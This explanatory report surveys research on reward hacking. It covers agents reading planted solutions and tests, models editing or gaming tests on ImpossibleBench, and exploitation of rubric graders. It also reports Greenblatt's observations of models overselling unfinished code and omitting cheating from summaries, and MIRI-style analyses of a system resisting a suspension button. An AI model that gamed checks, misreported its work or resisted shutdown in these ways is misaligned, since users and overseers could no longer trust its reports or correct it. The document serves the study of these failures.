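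The Terminal Bench experiment tested newer models with increasingly specific warnings, running each model once on each task with each prompt. The percentages below are the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid any unintended solution | There may be an information leak | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
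| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the five models, a general warning roughly halved the rate, and naming the forbidden material almost eliminated the behaviour. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because designers who knew about a particular flaw could usually fix it. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often after the general warning than without it, though the difference is about 11 tasks and could be due to chance. It still opened them in 16.3% of runs after an explicit ban on reading the folder. GLM-5.2 reasoned that the same ban prohibited reading the files but not running them.

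The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. The folder contained a note that, according to the paper, indicated that agents should stay out. But the note's printed text only explains what the files are for, so an agent might reasonably have thought it could read them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user, and offered to redo the work without them. The recording software counted this the same way as secretly copying the solution.

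Prompt wording mattered even more in *ImpossibleBench*. All of its prompts prohibited changing the tests, but the strictest one also told the model to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. On the self-contained problems with contradictory tests, this prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from as much as 92% with looser prompts to 1%, and o3's from more than 85% to 33%. The effect was much smaller on software projects, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%.

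Letting agents end the task by asking a person to intervene helped more on the software projects. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. An agent that has to keep submitting programs can't easily act on an instruction to stop, so a ban on cheating probably works better when the agent can also report that the task is broken.

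In the puzzle experiment, telling models that they would be replaced if they lost changed their behaviour only slightly, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under greater pressure. Forbidding hacks reduced every model's hacking rate, but not to zero.

### Capability

Whether more capable models cheat more depends on the study.

| Study | What it counts | As capability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | Generally more, but newer Claude models cheat less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
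| Cursor, as Rogero reports | Retrieving a known solution | Generally more, except among GPT models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Passing visible tests but failing hidden ones | Less |
| Thaman | Exploits in the record of a run | No consistent trend |
| Roth and colleagues | Using a planted shortcut in a game | No clear trend |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies count. *SpecBench* counts many honest failures as gaming, and weaker models make more of them. Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so differences in the gap between visible and hidden test scores came mainly from how well the programs did on the hidden tests. *ImpossibleBench* has the opposite bias because it counts only attempts that pass, so a model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest.

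Some shortcuts also require skill. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* suggests that the rate of a difficult exploit should jump once models can carry it out, but leaves open what happens as they improve further. Pan's traffic simulation showed such a jump in much smaller networks. A more capable model can also do more tasks honestly, which makes shortcuts less useful. Greater capability may therefore lead to more gaming or less, depending on whether a new model gains more skill at the task or at exploiting its check.

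A model's training may affect how often it reward hacks more than its capability does. In Thaman's standard tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 88.5% of the time and o3 87.9%, yet their rates of reward hacking were 0% and 11.8%. The closest comparison is between two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained model. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples after pretraining, reward hacked in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning instead, did so in 13.9%. The difference appeared in all four families of tasks. This is good evidence that training after pretraining matters, but the two models differed in more than their use of reinforcement learning.

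How often a model takes one kind of shortcut also doesn't reliably predict how often it will take another. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni tested four models on several benchmarks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often in the Terminal Bench experiment and least often on *ImpossibleBench*. On a third benchmark, EvilGenie, none of the four cheated in more than 2% of cases, so a developer who tested only on EvilGenie might conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

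### When cheating distorts the measurement

Cheating also makes capability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the time a human needs for tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model tested with the same setup. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover hidden tests. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

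The difficulty is deciding how to treat attempts in which a model cheats. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person two hours. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three.

| Treatment of the three cheating attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 7 out of 10, or 70% |
| Count them as failures | 4 out of 10, or 40% |
| Leave them out | 4 out of 7, or 57% |

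The model's time horizon is longer than two hours if the attempts in which it cheated are counted as successes or left out, and shorter if they are counted as failures. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting them as failures assumes that it couldn't have done the work honestly. Leaving them out assumes that those tasks were no harder than the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat more on hard tasks. Running the same tasks again with the shortcut removed would settle the matter, but simply collecting more attempts wouldn't, because the three figures rest on different assumptions about the cheating.

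### The features compared

The strength of the evidence varies widely from one feature to another, and nearly all of it comes from programming and similar computer work.

| Feature | Effect on reward hacking | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More steps or more code | Probably more | Weak to moderate: SpecBench includes honest failures, and Thaman's jump at five steps rests on about five chains |
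| Honest work becomes harder but the shortcut doesn't | More | Fairly strong: three benchmarks agree, and the contrary result has a plausible explanation |
| No honest way to pass | Often very high rates | Strong for coding agents, but rates vary greatly with tools and prompts |
| Repeated attempts | Somewhat more | Moderate: one direct comparison with a small effect |
| Agent can read or change the grader | More | Strong: direct comparisons in two benchmarks |
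| Answers within reach | More | Moderate: restricting files helped, but the highest rates have no comparison |
| Instruction not to cheat | Usually less, especially if it names the shortcut | Fairly strong for recent models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as a clear exception |
| A way to report a broken task | Less | Moderate: large effect on two OpenAI models, small on one Claude model |
| Greater capability | Depends on the model and the measure | Conflicting |
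| Training mainly by reinforcement learning | Probably more | Moderate: one close comparison, with other differences in training |

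## Tasks judged by people or by other models

Many tasks have no test suite, answer key or proof checker. Suppose a runner asks an assistant, "My shin has hurt for three weeks. Should I stop running?" No program can check whether the reply is good, so a developer training a model on such questions has to base the reward on the judgement of people or another model. Developers usually either train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, or have a language model score each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

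### Learning from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model learns from a sample of human comparisons and then scores the millions of answers that the assistant writes during training. It gives each answer a number. In the standard version, if answers A and B get the numbers a and b, the estimated chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If a reward model scores one output 2 points higher than another, the estimated chance that a person would prefer the first is 88%. An algorithm adjusts the reward model until these estimates fit the choices that people made.

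Approval can differ from quality at several stages. Raters reward only what they notice, so they may prefer a reply that confidently names the wrong injury to a correct one that admits doubt. If most raters make this mistake, the reward model will learn it. The reward model can also add its own mistakes, such as giving credit for length alone because the preferred answers in the sample happened to be longer. Training then pushes the assistant towards whatever the reward model overrates.

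Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, summarise the result, true quality rose, peaked and then declined as optimisation against a learned reward model continued. A simple curve of this shape shows why there is a best place to stop. Let d be how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and suppose that quality changes by

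Q = αd − βd².

α is how much training helps at first, and β is how quickly exploited scoring errors reduce the gain. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the peak is at d = 5, where Q = 2.5, and by d = 10 the whole gain is lost. As in the budget example, the proxy score can keep rising throughout.

Later researchers tried to make reward models harder to exploit by combining several of them, averaging their weights, or separating the part of the score that depends on length. Yang and colleagues point out that all these methods require extra reward models. They also found the same rise and fall with rubrics, which many developers now use instead.

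### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric replaces one overall impression with a list of specific questions. For the runner, it might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that the pain could be a stress fracture | 5 |
| Lists at least three warning signs | 3 |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the pain continues | 2 |
| Tells the runner to train through severe pain | −2 |

A language model decides whether each criterion is true of the answer. The reward is then

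(weight of wanted features present + weight of unwanted features absent) / total weight,

with all weights counted as positive. A reply that meets the first and third criteria, lists only two warning signs and avoids the bad advice scores (5 + 2 + 2)/12, or 0.75.

A careless grader might count two warning signs as three and give the reply full marks. This is a *grader failure*, which a more careful grader would fix. A *rubric failure* can happen even with a perfect grader. For example, a reply might meet every criterion but run to three pages and include an invented statistic. The grader would still have to give it full marks, because the rubric doesn't cover length or invented statistics.

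Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions that each came with a rubric. The grader was the cheap GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded answers from the same runs but had no influence on training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

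The panel used the same rubrics as the training grader, so any difference in their scores came from the grading. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria the model had just started to get credit for and counted those that all three judges rejected, giving heavier criteria more weight.

| Training grader | New credit rejected by the panel, medical | New credit rejected by the panel, science |
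|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise as the small one when they trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini.

Some of this rise could come from the measure itself, because once a model stops making real progress, grading errors will make up a larger share of any new credit, even if the model isn't exploiting them more. But with the weak grader, scores also got worse on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. They rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

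The graders' mistakes were mostly of a few simple kinds. In 36% of 53,447 cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, like the reply with two warning signs. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer had only implied. In the other 29%, the answer discussed the right topic or a related idea without making the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues think this pattern reflects a general weakness of rubric grading rather than a flaw in one model.

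Running three expensive judges throughout training is impractical for most developers, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the model itself. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. With the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the training grader's score kept rising almost to the end.

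In this test, showing the model the criteria also worked better than training it with a weak grader. When the untrained model could read the medical rubric, the panel gave its answers an average score of 0.75, so it could already meet most of the criteria when told what they were. The model trained with the weak grader, answering without the rubric, never scored above 0.38 at the checkpoints reported. Developers still try to train the behaviour in because real users rarely attach a rubric to their questions.

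### Why a better grader was not enough

To look for rubric failures, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one that GPT-OSS-120B had trained on medical questions. A panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when grading with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when rating overall quality without them.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
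|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

One possible explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, while less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell slightly, from 52% to 50%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

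This imbalance is hard to avoid. An expert can list the facts that a good answer about shin pain should contain, but not every way an answer could be misleading or tedious. This is another case of the problem of omitted attributes, because the objective leaves out the reader's time. A stronger grader only applies the list more accurately, so it can't penalize a false statement that no criterion covers. The strong grader still helped, because the model no longer got credit for criteria it hadn't met. Overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong grader as with the weak one on medical questions, and less than a fifth as much on science questions.

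Longer answers also contained more false claims. But for a given question, answers that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more claims of every kind, and the proportion that were false hardly changed. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims overall.

The trained answers may not have been as bad as their ratings. No person compared them with the originals, and the experiment checked the judges against medical and science experts only on individual criteria. The instructions for the overall ratings also told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, so the judges were likely to mark down the trained model's style. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and answers grew by two thirds instead of nearly tripling. HealthBench's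 rubrics also give more weight to avoiding errors, but the model didn't train on them, so this doesn't show that a more balanced rubric would have prevented the decline.

### Planting a known bias

The panel in that experiment was only a better judge, not a perfect one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach and planted a flaw in the reward themselves. One judge scored each answer normally. Another looked for a particular irrelevant feature and returned 1 if it was present and 0 if not. The training reward was

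normal score + 0.5 × feature.

An answer that normally scores 0.4 would therefore score 0.9 with the feature and rank above an answer that scored 0.8 without it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on instruction following and on health questions. In each run they gave a bonus for one of four features: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a certain layout. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its normal score levelled off or fell. In the other two, it didn't learn to add blessings when following instructions or to use the layout for health questions, possibly because these features were too rare in those runs for the model to come across them.

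How soon the model found a bonus depended on whether good answers already tended to have the feature. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
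| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Training reinforces a feature that often appears in good answers along with whatever made them good, but if the feature mostly appears in bad answers, the model has to explore for longer before it benefits from the bonus. There were only six runs, but the order was the same in both kinds of task and in the runs that the researchers repeated with smaller and larger bonuses. A developer looking for likely shortcuts could therefore start with harmless habits that good answers already share, such as the disclaimer at the end of a medical reply.

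Exploiting the bonus also made the models less useful. Training without a planted flaw raised the score on HealthBench from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. With the other two flaws, the model improved slightly but missed most of the gain from training without a flaw. All three models that exploited a bonus scored lower on instruction following than before training. Some of the affected models lost little on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which another language model compares answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge model favored the habits these models had picked up. If so, a developer who relied on that benchmark could miss the damage.

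Comparing answers from different stages of training made the shortcuts easier to find. An AI agent that did this found all six shortcuts, while monitors that examined each step separately missed three. For example, thousands of answers after step 478 contained self-praise, a pattern that would be hard to recognize from one odd answer.

### Randomly dropped criteria and program checks

A rubric may be easy to exploit partly because it never changes. If "well organised" earns credit on every question, a model can open every answer with the same tidy list. Yang and colleagues tried removing randomly chosen criteria from the reward at each training step, so that no shortcut would earn reward every time. They still scored all answers to a question on the same criteria, so the comparison was fair.

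The researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, score the models' answers to new questions. For the largest model trained without the remedy, the stronger judge's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

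| Largest model | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropping half the criteria reduced the fall on science questions to 16.4 points but didn't prevent it. In a separate medical test, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what mattered. The method also had little effect on the best score a model reached during training, which on medical questions was 31.5% with half the criteria dropped and 31.2% with the full rubric. A developer who can occasionally consult a stronger judge could therefore get much of the same benefit by stopping training when the score peaks. Each condition had only one run, so small differences may mean little.

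Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further. Neither version adds criteria that the rubric lacks, so an invented statistic that isn't penalized under the full rubric won't be penalized when half the criteria are removed.

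Another remedy is to let a program decide as many criteria as possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model copies the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model can't see the correct value, so it can't supply it when the answer leaves it out. The model judges the remaining criteria itself, using a written reference but not the image. An answer that fails an essential criterion gets no reward, however many minor ones it meets.

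To test the grader, the researchers gave it 1,000 faulty answers and counted how often it gave credit that they didn't deserve.

| Kind of faulty answer | With the program check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% |
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |

The program check helped in every case, but 18% is still a high rate of undeserved credit, which a model could discover in training. When the grader could also see the correct values, the rate for answers written to fool it rose to 22.4%.

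A model trained with this reward averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training questions, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for a model whose reward checked only the final answer. The untrained model averaged 73.5. This comparison shows that partial credit for other criteria is useful. It doesn't show how much the program check contributed, because no model was trained on a rubric graded entirely by a language model.

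A program could check about 61% of the criteria used to train the grader. The share would probably be much lower for a policy brief, where a program can confirm that the brief cites the right budget figure but not that its recommendation is wise. Giving checkable criteria more weight in such a task could make the reward more reliable but less relevant to the quality of the brief.

### Work that looks finished

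If graders reward the appearance of good work, models may learn to produce that appearance in general. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that this has happened. He reports that models often oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He sees this mostly on large or difficult tasks, on tasks other than ordinary software engineering, and on tasks whose results a program can't easily check.

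His evidence comes mainly from working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code so that several operations could run at once and a user could interrupt them. It added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, didn't implement the interruptions and ran no tests. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model reported that it had kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had actually converted the code, it said it hadn't.

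In another case, a model was combining several solutions to a task, one of which scored well only because it cheated. The model didn't mention this in its summary, but acknowledged the cheating as soon as it was asked. The models could evidently recognise these problems when prompted, so a lack of understanding doesn't fully explain the omissions.

Greenblatt calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He doesn't think it reflects deliberate sabotage or a coherent plan, and suspects the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. The rubric experiments make this plausible because they show models learning to satisfy a grader without improving the answer. But those experiments used small models and short written replies, and he doesn't know how Anthropic graded the tasks on which it trained Claude. He also allows for other causes. Some failures may reflect limited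 ability, and Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room for more text.

Having another model review the work helped, but the reviewers were sometimes misled by confident write-ups, and they missed cheating more often when they weren't told to look for it. He estimates that reviews and prompts designed for the particular problem resolved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another. Elaborate checklists slowed the work and added clutter.

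These are one user's observations, without a controlled comparison or a count of tasks. He says his habits probably make the problems more common, because he often gives models very hard tasks and leaves them to work alone for a long time. He expects the problems to be much less common when someone works closely with a model on ordinary programming. One reader replied to the post that agents in the AI Village project had behaved similarly, marking hacking challenges as completed without solving them and using a chess program in a tournament between agents.

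Transluce's later study of coding sessions supports his claim that overselling is common, at least for some users, but it doesn't establish that overselling is more common in hard-to-check work. To test that, someone would have to compare a model's reports on tasks of similar difficulty, some with an automatic check and some without.

Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it will almost disappear. These forecasts are for tasks that are as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.6. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is almost as hard as doing it.

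He also discussed a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as its best-aligned so far by a significant margin. He hadn't used it, but guessed from Anthropic's published reports that it was somewhat but not hugely better, partly because it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models. Cheating is easy to detect on those tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the model honestly describes work that nobody can readily check.

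## Limiting a task's scope, effort and side effects

If graders can't reliably judge difficult work, developers could instead limit how much an AI system does in pursuit of a flawed objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky favours a *task-directed* AI, which carries out a series of limited orders from its users and leaves the long-term planning to them. According to Arbital, this might be safer than an AI that pursues long-term goals of its own, because a task-directed AI can check with its users before and during each job and stops when the job is done. It may also need less power, so developers could build a less powerful system. One drawback is moral hazard, because a powerful and obedient system tempts its owners to abuse its power every time they use it.

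Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses the order "just paint all cars pink" to illustrate how hard it is to limit a task. The word "just" implies many limits that a human painter wouldn't need spelled out. The system mustn't paint everything in sight in case some of it counts as a car, or use a poisonous paint because it is cheaper. It mustn't build self-replicating painting machines that carry on after the last car. If it builds any machines, an abort button must stop both them and the system.

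### The cauldron

When Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron, it floods the room. The broom's objective left out most of what Mickey wanted, but even an objective with clear limits could lead to a flood. In an example from Arbital, the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m., and 0 otherwise. This objective covers only one cauldron and a limited time, and extra water doesn't raise the score.

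The broom maximises its *expected* score, which here equals the probability that the cauldron is full enough. That probability never reaches 100%, because the broom's camera might be faulty or its memory wrong. A broom that is 99.9% sure of success and has resources to spare will therefore use them to become slightly surer. Nate Soares makes this point in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a talk. Suppose the broom's options look like this.

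| Plan | Chance that the cauldron is full enough |
|---|---|
| Fill it once | 99% |
| Fill it and check the level | 99.9% |
| Fill it, check the level and add a bucket | 99.95% |
| Keep adding buckets until 1 p.m. | 99.99% |

A maximiser chooses the last plan, and would choose a more laborious one if it were even slightly more likely to work, so limiting the goal does not limit the effort.

Soares suggests that Mickey might score a flooded workshop at −10. If one more bucket raises the chance of a flood by one percentage point, it lowers Mickey's score by 0.1 on average. It also raises the chance of a full cauldron by 0.0005, so the harm is 200 times the benefit. The broom adds the bucket anyway because its own score doesn't include floods.

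A system with a limited goal can also contain a component with an unlimited one. Soares gives the example of a system with a bounded overall task and a component that tries to use memory as efficiently as possible. Unless developers understand the components, they may not notice that one of them has no stopping point.

One remedy is *satisficing*, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. If the broom needs only a 95% chance of success, it can fill the cauldron once and stop, since no other plan counts as better. According to Arbital, this finally makes the job a bounded task. But all four plans in the table pass the threshold, including the one that floods the room, and the rule doesn't favour the easiest plan.

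A satisficer accepts any plan that meets its target, even one that goes far beyond it, so what it does may depend on which plan it considers first. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gives the example of a clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would easily meet the requirement. A satisficer might also rewrite itself as a maximiser, because a maximiser would very probably reach the target.

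Mickey might want a button that suspends the broom, but a suspended broom can't fill the cauldron, so a capable maximiser has a reason to stop him pressing it. He could give the broom a score of 1 for being suspended whenever the button is on. If suspension is easier than filling the cauldron, though, the broom now has a reason to get the button pressed. Soares discusses a correction that removes both incentives by adding

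θ = best expected score from filling − best expected score from suspension

to the score whenever the button is on. If filling offers 0.999 and suspension offers 1, θ is −0.001, and the broom expects 0.999 either way. Unfortunately, this also removes any reason to keep the button working. The broom plans as if nobody will ever press it, and might delete the code that responds to it as useless. At the time of the talk, Soares knew of no method that avoided all these problems together.

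Rob Bensinger based his claim that even small tasks are unnatural goals, made in the discussion of Barnett's essay, on examples like the cauldron. He thought it was hard to rank all possible states of the world so that maximising the ranking completes the task and does no serious harm, and he knew of no obvious way to fix this, including through training.

The cauldron example supports the claim about ranking, since each repair leaves a gap. It gives much less support to the claim about training, because Mickey writes the broom's objective by hand and the broom searches for whatever scores highest. A system that had learned from thousands of people filling cauldrons might never search that way.

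### Charging for side effects

Listing every kind of damage is hopeless, so Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose charging an AI for any important change to the world, good or bad. The system maximises

U = u − µR,

where u is its score on the task, R measures its impact, and µ sets how much impact counts. They put an upper limit on u, at a level the system can approach without much difficulty, so that success can never pay for an enormous impact. R has no upper limit.

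Suppose plan A is to fill the cauldron once, with a task score of 0.96 and an impact of 1. Plan B is to keep pouring, with a task score of 0.999 and an impact of 10. Doing nothing scores 0.

| µ | Plan A | Plan B | Do nothing | The system chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.959 | 0.989 | 0 | Plan B |
| 0.01 | 0.950 | 0.899 | 0 | Plan A |
| 1 | −0.040 | −9.001 | 0 | Nothing |

In this example, the system chooses plan A for any µ between about 0.004 and 0.96, so Mickey could find a suitable value by starting high and lowering µ until the broom moves. This works only if plan A has a sufficiently lower impact than flooding the room. If plan A's impact were 9.7, the system would not choose it at any value of µ, and as Mickey lowered µ, the broom would go straight from doing nothing to flooding the room.

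Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the developers of a real system might lower µ a million times without any effect, then pass the safe range with the next step. There may not even be a safe range, because people would notice, report and argue about almost anything useful that a powerful AI did, and it might change economic policy or the later development of AI. The system could predict some of these effects, so even modest help would count as a large impact.

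The harder problem is to define R. Every action changes the world in some way, and small changes can grow. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on election day, which leads him to change his mind and decide a close election. They don't want to count this as high impact, because any number of trivial events could have done the same and nobody could have predicted it. So they compare probabilities in advance between a world in which the AI is turned on and one in which it never is. To make the second world a real possibility, they imagine sending the start signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing.

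They suggest several ways to measure the difference between the two worlds.

| What to compare | Sign of a large impact | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and share prices in Shanghai | Some combination of these facts becomes much more or less likely | A system that had already taken control could set the facts to whatever values it liked |
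| How much it matters to know that the AI came on | The knowledge greatly changes how well people's possible goals are likely to be met | Somebody has to choose a set of goals that covers what people care about |
| The traces that the AI leaves | An ideal investigator could detect it from a small sample of later evidence | With all the evidence, the investigator might detect even a harmless AI |
| The overall spread of possible futures | The future becomes much more predictable or takes on an unusual pattern | A dangerous future might have the same statistical pattern as an ordinary one |

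For the list of facts, R could be the largest change the AI makes to the probability of any combination of them. If one combination has a 2% chance without the AI and a 5% chance with it, and no other combination's probability changes by more, R is 0.03. The list only has to be long and varied enough that a system couldn't gather much power without disturbing something on it, so it needn't include what people value.

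None of these measures distinguishes side effects people dislike from the results they asked for. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that builds a house for its operator. Living there might affect the operator's career and the local economy for years, so the system could lower its impact by building the house and keeping the operator out. They suggest exempting any effects caused by completing the task. That would allow the operator to move in, but it would also exempt the collapse of a badly designed house. And it wouldn't exempt the cost of the bricks, which the operator expects to pay.

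A system that minimises R as hard as it can may also do so in strange ways. Arbital's examples include freezing everything within reach, altering people's brains so that they don't notice what has changed, and cancelling out the good effects of the task. The penalty is another objective, so a powerful maximiser can look for loopholes in it too. The system would therefore have to reduce its impact to a reasonable level and then stop trying, which Arbital calls *mild optimisation*. But someone who knew how to build this property into the penalty could presumably have built it into the broom's original objective.

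Armstrong and Levinstein also consider how a low-impact system could do anything important. The simplest way is to exempt its messages from the impact penalty, but then the penalty does nothing to make the advice in them safe.

A more careful version exempts a result that might have happened anyway. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand shares, and if it fails to turn on, a random draw chooses instead, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the share that does best. The designers tell the AI to have a low impact compared with the world in which the draw picked the best share. The AI can then pick that share, because someone could have become rich that way without it, but it can't take over the stock exchange. This works only if luck has a reasonable chance of producing the result. A random draw has practically no chance of finding a cure for cancer, for example.

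Another proposal uses two AIs to deflect an asteroid with a laser, one working out the horizontal aim and the other the vertical. Each considers only the case in which the other is switched off and the laser misses, so each counts its own answer as low-impact, but together they hit the asteroid. The method fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working. The proposal also shows how low-impact systems could accidentally do great damage together. Armstrong and Levinstein know of a patch for this but aren't reassured by it, because people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may happen before the system is safe.

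### Staying close to what people would do

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed limiting how unusual a system's choices can be. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her *quantilizer*, which starts from a range of actions weighted by how likely a person would be to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction, q. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

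This limits harm even if nobody has specified what counts as harm. Restricting the choice to the top tenth makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely as before. In general, if a person has probability D(a) of taking action a, the quantilizer takes it with probability of at most D(a)/q. If no action has a negative cost, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the ordinary actions) / q.

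Suppose people who fill cauldrons flood the room once in a thousand attempts, and each flood costs 10. Their expected cost from floods is 0.01 per attempt. For a 0.1-quantilizer it is at most 0.1, or one flood in a hundred attempts. For a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 1, or one flood in ten attempts. These limits are reached only if every plan that causes a flood ranks in the top fraction. A maximiser would flood the room every time if flooding ranked first.

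The same reasoning applies to broken crockery and any other harm that people rarely cause. A quantilizer is also unlikely to hand its job over to a maximiser if people would hardly ever do so. Choosing the best of ten randomly drawn lunch menus from local caterers gives similar protection, because no menu becomes more than ten times as likely as it would be in a single random draw. Searching millions of possible menus for the highest score offers almost none of this protection.

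Taylor and colleagues think the main problem is finding a suitable range of ordinary actions. A random action from that range has to be safe, and a random one from the top 1% has to be likely to succeed. Many everyday tasks probably meet both conditions, since most people can fill a cauldron and few do much damage. The conditions are harder to meet for inventions. If only one in a billion of the research plans that people might try would cure a disease, the top fraction q has to be about one in a billion. The bound then allows a billion times the ordinary harm, so it provides almost no protection.

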